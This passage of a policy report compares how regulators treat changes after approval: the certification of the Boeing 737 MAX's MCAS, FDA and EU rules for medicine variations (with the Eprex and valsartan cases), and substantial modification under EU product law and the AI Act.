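Boeing relied mainly on pilots to deal with an MCAS failure. It assumed they would take one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A full activation of 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds.

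MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had countered it. Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because it expected the crew to return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. If the crew only partly corrected the position, the next activation would add to the remaining error.

The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. Part of it dates to at least 1968, and the panel found no studies to support it. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test scenario with one of Boeing's own test pilots in which a 10-second response was "catastrophic".

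A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other warnings, which can distract the crew from the stabilizer's movement. Boeing did not fully assess the workload this would create. It had not identified MCAS as subject to the FAA's rule on equipment that pilots use, so nobody designed human-factors tests for it.

Many pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had described it in the draft operating manual but removed the description in early 2016, around the time of Revision D. The company had no formal process to ensure that specialists in every relevant field agreed. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS.

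Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA worried that the many differences between the models might together require more training. Boeing replied that FAA guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects and that its earlier projects offered no precedent for doing so. The agency accepted this answer on 26 January 2016.

### What the FAA knew

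Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that they had followed the established process, but that limitations in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

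The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, judged both organisations more harshly. They blamed a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had become too close to the company. They also argued that the regulations were inadequate if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash within five months.

The panel's account helps explain how the FAA knew about MCAS but misunderstood it. Boeing had briefed some FAA staff, although the panel could not see what Boeing had told them. Many of Boeing's formal submissions were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several files. Boeing did not add the low-speed function to some of these documents. FAA engineers could not have learned from the submissions which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

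The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, and engineers who knew this would have had reason to ask for further analysis. But the FAA would also have needed the information earlier, since Boeing sent its preliminary safety assessment too late for the agency to influence the design. Keeping the decision at the FAA would have helped little if its engineers had been reviewing an outdated description.

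### The 2020 Act

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. FAA (2022), a summary of the agency's review, lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabilizer among the safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilot enough control to override it. HSToday reported that the FAA made the findings of compliance itself this time instead of delegating them to Boeing.

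Senate Commerce Committee staff alleged that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, even though the FAA had kept those findings for itself. The staff based their work partly on whistleblowers' disclosures.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires makers of large airliners to give "safety critical information" to the FAA itself, even if the agency has delegated the related findings. The legal definition covers three items that would all have applied to MCAS: systems that can change the flight path without a crew command, the safety assessments of those systems, and any handling fault that would break the rules if software did not correct it.

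Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any later change in the design or analysis that would materially alter this information. The 2023 policy against classing such changes as minor applies to companies amending a type certificate they already hold. It gave the FAA and ODA holders six months to revise their procedures. The duty to disclose also covers companies still applying for a certificate, which matters more here because Boeing revised MCAS before the FAA had certified the MAX. If the Act had been in force, Boeing would have had to report the low-speed function and its greater authority.

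The Act directed the FAA to require manufacturers to update their safety assessments after significant design changes, using realistic estimates of how quickly pilots respond. The FAA revised its general rule on system safety in August 2024, more than twenty years after an advisory group had recommended an update.

The Act also bars the FAA from delegating findings about a critical design feature until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must approve each member of an ODA unit, and it can impose larger penalties on companies that put undue pressure on unit members.

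### Boeing's powers in 2026

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version, on 20 October 2026. It was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the Act, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Boeing still obtained an amended type certificate, so the MAX 10 is legally another derivative of the 1967 design.

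The MAX 10 has an improved system for handling false angle-of-attack readings, and other versions will get it later. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that any newly certificated 737 must have the improved protections from October 2027, and that airlines must update their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Pilots will also be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

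Boeing kept its ODA throughout, though with fewer powers. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting it issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it extended the restriction to the 787 because of production faults. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and returned the task to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

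An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, so, as Airways points out, the restored power does not let Boeing certify the MAX's type design. The FAA's comparison of alternating weeks is good evidence that Boeing can inspect finished aircraft reliably, but little evidence of how the company would assess a change like the one to MCAS.

### Design organisation approval in Europe

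EASA approves the design organisation itself. A company that wants a type certificate for an airliner must normally hold a design organisation approval. To get one, it must show EASA that it has competent staff, documented procedures, and a system for having evidence of compliance checked by people who did not produce it. EASA then audits the company to make sure it follows those procedures.

An approved European design organisation may classify changes as major or minor under an agreed procedure and approve the minor ones itself. Since 2019, EASA has also been able to let these companies approve certain major changes within a defined scope. They use their own powers and take responsibility for the result, whereas staff in an ODA unit act for the FAA. European engineers therefore do not have to represent both the regulator and their employer, though they still work for a company that wants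 its aircraft approved.

EASA also decides how closely to examine each part of a project, based on how novel, complex and critical it is and on the company's record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it unclear how staff chose which items to present to the FAA office overseeing Boeing, and noted that other authorities have published guidelines for this. Such criteria might have drawn attention to MCAS, which Boeing's engineers did not consider novel, but only if the regulator had an accurate description of it.

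EASA also reviewed the MAX before the crashes, but its review did not prevent them. EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures, which Boeing treated as an internal document. Even that analysis covered only the high-speed version of MCAS.

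## Post-approval changes to medicines

Regulators approve a medicine's manufacturing process along with the product because nobody can describe a medicine as completely as drawings and specifications describe an aircraft's design. A company that changes the process may therefore need permission even if the active ingredient stays the same.

The manufacturing process is especially important for biological medicines, such as vaccines and proteins made in genetically engineered cells. A therapeutic protein is much larger than a molecule like aspirin, whose exact structure a chemist can write out. The protein also has to fold into the right shape, and a single vial may hold many slightly different versions of it. If a factory changes how it feeds the cells, this mixture can change in ways that laboratory tests miss. Chemically synthesised medicines also depend on the process, because each reaction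 can leave traces of unwanted substances.

In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a biological medicine for anaemia, replaced the ingredient that kept it stable. Some patients then stopped making red blood cells. From 2012 a Chinese factory made valsartan, a synthetic blood-pressure drug, by a new process that contaminated it with a probable carcinogen. Both changes had been in use for years before regulators acted.

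### Reporting tiers in the United States

Section 314.70 of 21 CFR covers drugs sold under a new drug application (NDA). The company must notify the FDA of every change to a condition set in the approved application that goes beyond the variations the application already allows. It chooses how to notify the agency according to the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* gives the rule as it stood in August 2026.

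| Route | Potential for harm | When the company may sell the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | A new synthesis that may alter the drug's impurities |
| Changes being effected in 30 days | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless it objects | A new container closure that does not affect quality |
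| Changes being effected | Moderate, in categories the FDA designates | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement | An extra test in the drug's specification |
| Annual report | Minimal | At once; the company reports the change in its next annual report | A replacement machine of the same design |

The company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it sells the changed drug, whichever route it uses. Even the annual report has to include the test data. During the 30-day wait, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs prior approval. If the FDA later rejects a change already in effect, it can order the company to stop distributing the changed drug.

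As with device labels, the direction of a change can determine whether it needs prior approval. A company may strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, but it generally must wait for approval before weakening one.

A drug company classifies its own changes, as a device maker does, but it can't simply record a reportable change in a letter to file. The FDA will eventually learn of each change, but it may not review each one thoroughly. Around the time of the valsartan recalls, the agency was receiving more than 5,000 quality-related supplements a year.

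### Variations in the European Union

Under EU law, a change to an authorised medicine is a variation, and there are three main types. MedPath's *European Commission Publishes New Variations Guidelines to Streamline Drug Lifecycle Management* describes Type IA as minor changes with minimal impact, Type IB as minor changes that require notification, and Type II as major changes, such as a new indication. A company can make a Type IA change and tell the regulator afterwards, similar to reporting a change in an annual report in the US. For a Type IB change, it notifies the regulator and waits in case the regulator objects. A Type II change needs approval.

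The American rule gives a general test and examples, while the European Commission publishes a long annex that assigns particular changes to types and lists the documents needed for each change. This leaves companies less to judge, but the annex can't cover every change. A company that submits an unlisted change as Type II must now justify that choice in detail, according to Mondaq's *European Commission publishes new variation guidelines for medicines*. Under the previous guidelines, only unlisted changes submitted as Type IB needed such a justification. The new requirement may discourage companies from submitting changes for full review unnecessarily.

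The revised regulation has applied since 1 January 2025, and the new guidelines, which replaced a 2013 version, since 15 January 2026, according to *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework* by the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies (HMA). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in *New variations guidelines* that the revision was partly a response to a rising number of applications.

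### Established conditions and change protocols

A company that sells a medicine worldwide needs many regulators to accept the same change. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, wrote that worldwide approval of even a simple manufacturing change could take more than five years. The company may have to keep using the old process for countries that have not yet approved the new one.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common technical guidelines, tried to make post-approval changes easier with its Q12 guideline. The ICH's regulatory members adopted it in November 2019, and the EMA published it as *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* (2019).

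Q12 introduced "established conditions", which PDA (2024), an industry association, defines as legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality. A company has to report any change to an established condition, under a reporting category it agreed with the regulator beforehand. It can change anything else without a submission. A3P's *ICH Q12 implementation*, which describes the draft guideline, gives critical process settings, manufacturing sites, specifications and storage conditions as examples of established conditions.

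Suppose a company grows a protein in a tank. Its studies show that the protein degrades above 38 °C, but that stirring speed makes no difference between 80 and 120 turns a minute. The company proposes the temperature as an established condition and treats the stirring speed as background information. If the regulator agrees, the company must report a later increase to 39 °C, but it can raise the stirring speed from 90 to 110 turns a minute on its own authority.

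The regulator therefore helps decide what matters before anyone has a particular change to defend. But that decision depends on the quality of the studies behind it. If faster stirring damages the protein in a way that nobody measured, the company can increase the stirring speed without telling anyone.

Q12 also covers post-approval change management protocols. These resemble predetermined change control plans for devices, except that the drug company still reports each change when it makes it. A company that plans to open a second factory might promise that three batches from the new site will match those from the first in purity and stability. Section 314.70 already allowed such protocols in the United States. Once the FDA has approved the protocol, the company may be able to report the change by a lighter route, such as a 30-day notice instead of prior approval.

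Q12 did not change national laws. *Now online*, an article on the 2017 draft, quotes the ICH as promising to apply the ideas in the meantime "to the extent possible under the existing regulation". The EU's new guidelines now include a category for the document that records a company's established conditions. In *New EC Variations Guidelines now in full effect*, Freyr Solutions also expects companies to use change protocols more.

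### When laboratory tests are enough

A company that changes how it makes a biological medicine has to do a comparability study to find out whether the clinical trials of the old version still apply to the new one. The standard method comes from another ICH guideline, *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (FDA, 2005).

Under Q5E, the two versions do not have to be identical. They must be "highly similar", and the company must know enough about the medicine to predict that any remaining differences will not make it less safe or effective. If laboratory analysis alone can establish this, the company needs no new animal studies or clinical trials. Whether it can depends on the results and on how much the company understands about the molecule:

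- If suitable tests find the versions highly similar and the company foresees no harm, they are comparable.
- If the versions look similar but the tests could have missed an important difference, the company should use better tests or study the drug in animals or people.
- If the tests find small differences, the versions can still be comparable, provided the company can justify from experience why the differences are harmless.
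- If the tests find small differences that might be harmful, more laboratory data probably won't settle the question, and the company should consider animal or clinical studies.

For example, a company might find that its new process attaches slightly different sugar molecules to a protein. If earlier studies found that variation within the same range didn't affect patients, the company could rely on laboratory tests. But if nobody knows what these sugars do in the body, the company can't tell from laboratory tests whether the difference matters, however exactly they measure it.

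Q5E warns companies not to rely on the tests they use to release each batch. They choose those tests to confirm routine quality, and a new process may introduce a fault that the old one never produced. A company that adds a raw material may therefore have to develop a new test. Q5E also recommends measuring the same property by methods that work on different principles, because one may detect a difference that another cannot.

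Some differences take months to appear. A trace of an enzyme might slowly break down the protein in storage, or metal ions might leach from the container and activate such an enzyme. The FDA therefore recommends stability studies when a change could have such effects.

Small changes can also add up, as they do in devices and aircraft. Q5E asks companies to check past data for "drift" over a series of changes. It suggests using material from the main clinical trials as a reference point, which would stay the same with each new version.

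### Eprex

Eprex contains epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. People with chronic kidney disease often make too little of this hormone. The manufacturer originally stabilised Eprex with albumin, a protein from human blood. In 1998 it replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80 and glycine because of fears that albumin could transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, but the change led to a different harm.

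Some patients developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost completely stops producing red cells. Their immune systems had made antibodies against the drug. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* explains that these antibodies also neutralised the patients' own erythropoietin. The patients therefore came to depend on blood transfusions.

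Doctors had reported only three such cases in the first few years of epoetin treatment, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*. That review puts the peak in cases in 2001, while others put it in 2002 and 2003. In 2002, four years after the reformulation, European authorities advised against injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with chronic kidney disease.

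*Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* reports that more than 90% of the cases since 1998 were in patients who took Eprex. Published estimates for 1998 to 2003 range from 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years for Eprex, where one patient-year means one patient treated for a year. For Epogen and Procrit, American brands with the same active ingredient, epoetin alfa, they range from 0.06 to 0.2. The difference suggests that the cause was Eprex's formulation and not epoetin alfa itself. However, injection under the skin also increased the risk, and doctors may not have used that route equally often for each brand.

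Even at the highest of these rates, a trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have produced only 0.45 cases on average. A single case would not have shown that the new stabiliser was responsible.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that polysorbate 80 drew chemicals out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and these chemicals strengthened the immune response to the drug. The other is that Eprex was less stable without albumin, especially when warm, and its molecules formed clumps that the immune system was more likely to attack.

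*Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* describes how the manufacturer later switched to coated stoppers. The disease then became rare again. This fits the first explanation but does not prove it, because doctors had also been told to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients. Either way, the company had not intended to change the active ingredient. Comparing the protein before and after the change might have found nothing wrong if the comparison left out the syringe, or if the samples had stayed cold.

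Q5E came after these events. It lists long-term treatment, injection under the skin and a drug's relationship to the body's own proteins among the factors that can affect the risk of an immune reaction. All three applied to Eprex. A reviewer who used Q5E in 1998 would have had good reason to worry about antibodies, but a trial of ordinary size would still have been unlikely to settle whether the worry was justified.

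### Valsartan

Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical makes the active ingredient in valsartan tablets, which other companies produce. In November 2011 the company approved a new manufacturing process to increase yield and lower costs, according to FDA's warning letter *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018). The new process used a different solvent.

EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) recounts how European regulators later worked out what went wrong. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine. Valsartan manufacturers also used sodium nitrite to destroy azide left over from the process. Under acidic conditions, the nitrite and the dimethylamine can form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals and probably in humans. To predict this, the company's chemists would have had to consider the solvent's possible breakdown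 products as well as the chemicals they had added.

On 6 June 2018, a customer complained to Zhejiang Huahai about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. The test produces a chromatogram, a graph that shows different substances as separate peaks. The unknown peak was NDMA. *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* stresses that the discovery was incidental and did not come from the routine checks on each batch.

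The company had already seen a peak in the same part of the graph but had dismissed it as noise. FDA investigators found at least one unidentified peak there in results for test batches from 2012, so the company had failed to follow up a clue for about six years.

Recalls began in July 2018, and the EU opened its review on 5 July. The FDA inspected the factory that summer and put the company on an import alert in September. In its warning letter of 29 November, the agency faulted the company for not assessing whether carcinogenic impurities could form and for not considering whether the new process needed new tests. The company replied that predicting NDMA would have gone beyond normal industry practice, but the FDA rejected this defence.

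Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out that the agency's own leaders had seemed more sympathetic. In a statement reported in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Updates Investigation into Sartan Products; Notes Drug Shortages*, they acknowledged that "neither regulators nor industry fully understood" how the impurity could form in this process. The company could have investigated an unexplained peak without predicting NDMA, though it may be right that few chemists would have predicted NDMA in 2011.

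Stricter classification might not have prevented the contamination. American rules already require prior approval for a change in synthesis that may affect a drug's impurities. An FDA reviewer would have needed to ask about NDMA or notice the peak, and regulators understood the danger no better than the company did.

The risk to each patient was small. The EMA's worst case was 29.5 additional cancers per 100,000 patients, assuming six years of exposure to the highest levels of NDMA and four years to the highest levels of a related impurity (Spinei, 2019, *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*).

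Withdrawing valsartan was also risky. *Hypertension trials update* reports that the recalls affected about 40% of the patients who took it in Germany. Valsartan ran short in the United States, and the FDA expected shortages of similar drugs. It therefore let companies sell some batches of losartan, one of these drugs, that contained more of an impurity than the agency's interim limit allowed. Gottlieb, in *FDA Statement on the agency's list of known nitrosamine-free valsartan*, explained that patients who abruptly stopped treatment faced a much greater danger, such as a stroke.

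### Rare harms and missing tests

Regulators could have looked for the right harm from the new version of Eprex and still missed it. Scientists already knew that patients can develop antibodies to protein drugs, so a careful trial would have checked for them. But the new version harmed so few of the patients who took it that a company could find them only by watching a very large group for a long time.

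The company's usual release tests for valsartan did not include one for NDMA, so repeating them on thousands of batches would not have revealed the contamination. A suitable test on a single contaminated batch could have revealed it.

Monitoring patients after the change also works better for a harm like the one from Eprex than for cancer. Pure red cell aplasia is so rare that even a modest cluster of cases stands out. Spinei puts a person's lifetime risk of cancer at about one in two, so roughly 50,000 of 100,000 patients would develop it anyway, and doctors would have had little chance of noticing another 30.

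After the valsartan contamination, European regulators asked companies to look for the same hazard in other medicines. From September 2019, every company with a chemically synthesised medicine on the EU market had to check whether its ingredients and processes could give rise to NDMA or similar impurities. A company that found a risk had to test the medicine and, if the test was positive, fix the problem. The EMA later extended the exercise to biological medicines, where the risk proved low. It also postponed the final deadlines to 2023 because companies struggled to develop sensitive enough tests.

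By then regulators had also learned of NDMA in ranitidine, a drug for heartburn and ulcers. They suspected that ranitidine itself breaks down into NDMA over time. If so, a test on a fresh batch could miss much of it. The EU suspended all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

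## Substantial modification in EU law

Before selling many kinds of product in the EU, from toys and lifts to medical devices, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements. A substantial modification is a later change large enough that EU law treats the result as a new product, which needs its own assessment. Whoever modifies the product in this way takes on the duties of a manufacturer, even if they had only bought it.

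The concept of substantial modification comes from guidance on physical goods. The EU has since written versions of it into laws on machinery, cybersecurity and AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also developed a separate rule for modified general-purpose AI models.

### The Blue Guide

The European Commission (2022), in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, gives a general test that is not legally binding. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, sets out its three criteria in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modified product counts as new if:

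1. its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
3. someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

All three criteria must apply. If a workshop fits a saw with a much more powerful motor and resells it, the saw may throw wood harder than its maker considered, so it is probably a new product. But the law firm CMS explains that the Blue Guide treats replacing a worn motor as maintenance, even if the new motor performs better because technology has improved, as long as the saw stays within the use and range of performance its designers planned for.

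The 2022 edition added a section on software, which the law firm Cooley (2022) describes as setting a three-point test for updates. Manufacturers may treat a software update as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance with the applicable requirements. This differs little in practice from the FDA's approach, because most bug fixes don't need a new submission to the FDA either.

According to CERRE, when a modified product needs a new conformity assessment, the Blue Guide does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the modification did not affect.

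### Machinery, connected products and medical devices

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes a similar test binding. A modification of a machine by physical or digital means is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The hazard or risk must also be serious enough to need new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety controls.

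Suppose a factory updates the software of a robot arm so that it moves faster than its manufacturer planned. The update is substantial if the factory then has to install a light curtain, which stops the arm when somebody breaks its beam, and change the safety controls to work with it. If the existing fence and controls are still sufficient, the update is not substantial, even though the faster arm is somewhat more dangerous. Article 3(16) of the Regulation is therefore narrower than the Blue Guide, under which an increase in risk can be enough to make a modification substantial.

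The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as baby monitors, smartwatches and computer programs. Under Article 3(30), a change after sale is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The Act's recitals give the example of an update that adds a new input element to an application (European Union, 2024). Attackers could use it to send harmful data, so the manufacturer must make sure the application checks what it receives. Under the recitals, the same rule applies whether such a feature is released separately or with a security patch.

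The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding and includes 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Under an earlier draft, as CERRE describes it, manufacturers were to ask whether an update opens new routes or methods of attack, and whether it changes the likelihood or severity of known risks. The Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

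The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group addresses software changes in MDCG 2020-3, a document revised in 2023 that covers devices certified under the EU's older directives. These devices can stay on sale for a transitional period under the newer Medical Device Regulation unless their design or intended purpose changes significantly. Manufacturers use a flowchart to classify a software change and can compare it with examples of significant and non-significant changes.

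CERRE recommends the format of MDCG 2020-3 for AI because engineers need guidance they can use. The examples may not apply to AI, because the test for a "significant" change in MDCG 2020-3 determines whether an old certificate still covers a device, while the test in the AI Act determines whether a system needs a new assessment.

### The AI Act's definition

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. These systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

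Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification of an AI system in four parts.

The definition covers changes made after an AI system has gone on sale or into use, and it applies to the whole system, not only the model. CERRE distinguishes changes to the model (such as fine-tuning) from changes to the rest of the system (such as new tools or system prompts), to safeguards, and to how people supervise the system. For example, if a bank stops having staff review an AI system's credit decisions, the system may no longer meet the requirement for human oversight, even though its software is unchanged.

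A change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The baseline for judging a change is therefore a set of documents as well as a version of the software. The same change to the same system could be substantial for one provider but not for another that had planned and assessed it.

Under the AI Act, a change can be a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. Unlike the Blue Guide, this test does not require the risk to increase. Read literally, it might cover an update that makes a system more accurate, since accuracy is one of the requirements. CERRE suggests a higher threshold, under which a change would count if it added functions that create new or greater risks, or significantly affected performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Adding "significantly"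 would bring the rule closer to the FDA's test for a new 510(k), but it would also invite the same disagreements about what the word means.

A change to the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system is enough by itself to make a modification substantial. By contrast, under the Blue Guide, a new purpose makes a product new only if the hazard or the level of risk also changes. CERRE thinks that moving a system from one Annex III use to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification, but finds the law less clear when a company extends a system within the same listed use.

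A high-risk system that has undergone a substantial modification counts as a new system under Article 43(4), so it needs a new conformity assessment.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This exemption may no longer apply if the system's performance moves outside the limits in the risk assessment.

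The AI Act's provision for planned changes is its nearest equivalent to the FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the FDA explains in much more detail what a plan should contain. CERRE observes that providers have a "strategic choice" in how broadly they define the initial assessment. A provider that describes future changes broadly may avoid later assessments, but must analyse more possible versions of its system at the start. The Act does not specify how precise a description must be for a change to count as planned.

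### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system it did not build. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, lists three ways this can happen: the company puts its own name or trademark on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

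CERRE gives the example of a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose chat system without altering the model. The company connects to the system through the developer's programming interface (API) and writes a template that makes it compare CVs with a job description and return a ranked shortlist. Because this new purpose is high-risk, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool and needs a conformity assessment.

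The answer is less clear if the company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Staff in the human resources department might use it to summarise CVs, and later to compare candidates' skills and degrees. At some point they may be using it for recruitment in the sense of Annex III, though nobody decided to deploy it for that. An AI agent that can plan and use tools might even start such work by itself during a broader task. CERRE doubts that these cases suit Article 25, which assumes that somebody deliberately chose the purpose.

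The original provider must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. But the Act also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give, with no similar exception. A developer that bans high-risk uses might therefore still have to assist a customer whose high-risk system includes its product.

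The Act also doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. A developer with thousands of API customers may never learn that one of them has turned its product into a recruiting tool.

### Changes to a recruitment tool

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor's conformity assessment covers ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in the initial assessment, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider and need a new assessment.

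CERRE also describes four smaller changes, which are harder to classify.

In the first case, the retailer uses the unchanged system for all its job vacancies. The system still ranks external candidates, so its use stays within the recruitment category in Annex III. But the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs, and a score that predicts how well someone will stack shelves may be a poor guide to how well they would do as an accountant. The Act's definition refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, so there is a strong argument that this change is substantial.

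The HR department also periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups. Suppose the original system shortlisted 40% of qualified applicants under 50 and 38% of those over 50, and the plan in the initial assessment allowed annual retraining as long as the gap stayed below 5 percentage points. If the retrained system shortlists 42% and 36%, the 6-point gap puts it outside the plan, even though the plan covered retraining. That would be harder to establish if the plan set no limit. Without any plan, the retailer would have to decide whether the larger gap affects compliance with the Act's requirements, for which there is no general numerical threshold.

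The department might instead use the vendor's controls to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, without changing the code or the training data. The vendor must have expected some adjustments, because it built the controls, but it may not have tested every setting. If it tested the system with work experience counting for 10% to 30% of the score and the retailer raises this to 80%, the system could start to exclude nearly all young applicants. The retailer might then have made a substantial modification just by changing a setting. A vendor could prevent this by limiting the controls to the range it had tested.

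Finally, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions. This may be the hardest of the four changes to describe as maintenance, since the original accuracy tests used a different model. Whether it counts as a substantial modification also depends on what the vendor planned. The vendor could assess in advance how it would test any replacement model and which results it would accept, but as with medical devices built on foundation models, it can't specify what another company's next model will be like.

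CERRE argues that the Commission should generally keep routine changes outside the rule, because providers might otherwise put off improving their systems. Technology companies would benefit from this reading, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Still, the slow updating of medical AI suggests that the concern about delayed improvements is reasonable. CERRE also proposes periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, and acknowledges that these would add to the cost of compliance.

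### An update that degrades another system

CERRE's second example is a hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward after surgery. It uses stricter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms.
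- System D helps staff allocate beds and decide when to discharge patients, partly on the basis of System C's results.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

Suppose System C sounds an alarm when a high-risk patient's heart rate passes 110 beats a minute, or when a low-risk patient's passes 130. The old version of System A rated a 75-year-old woman as high-risk, but the new version rates her as low-risk. When her heart rate reaches 120 after surgery, System C no longer alerts a nurse, as it would have before the update. The new rating may be a better estimate of her overall risk, but System C's vendor chose the 130-beat threshold for patients the old version rated as low-risk. System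 D may also receive a lower estimate of her chance of deteriorating, and its recommendations could lead staff to discharge her too soon.

Nobody has changed System C, so its vendor has no modification to classify. In aviation, the manufacturer would have to show that the areas affected by a change still comply, and it usually has the designs to do so. System A's vendor may not even know which other products the hospital has connected to its own. CERRE points to the AI Act's rules on supplier agreements and on monitoring after sale, but considers it unresolved how the companies should divide responsibility. Only the hospital is certain to know about all four systems, so it is the most practical place to test them together, though it may lack the staff and information.

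### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The definition in Article 3(23) doesn't work well for general-purpose models, because it compares a change with a conformity assessment for a particular purpose, and these models have no such assessment. The AI Act regulates them under separate rules, which require providers to document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risks those models create.

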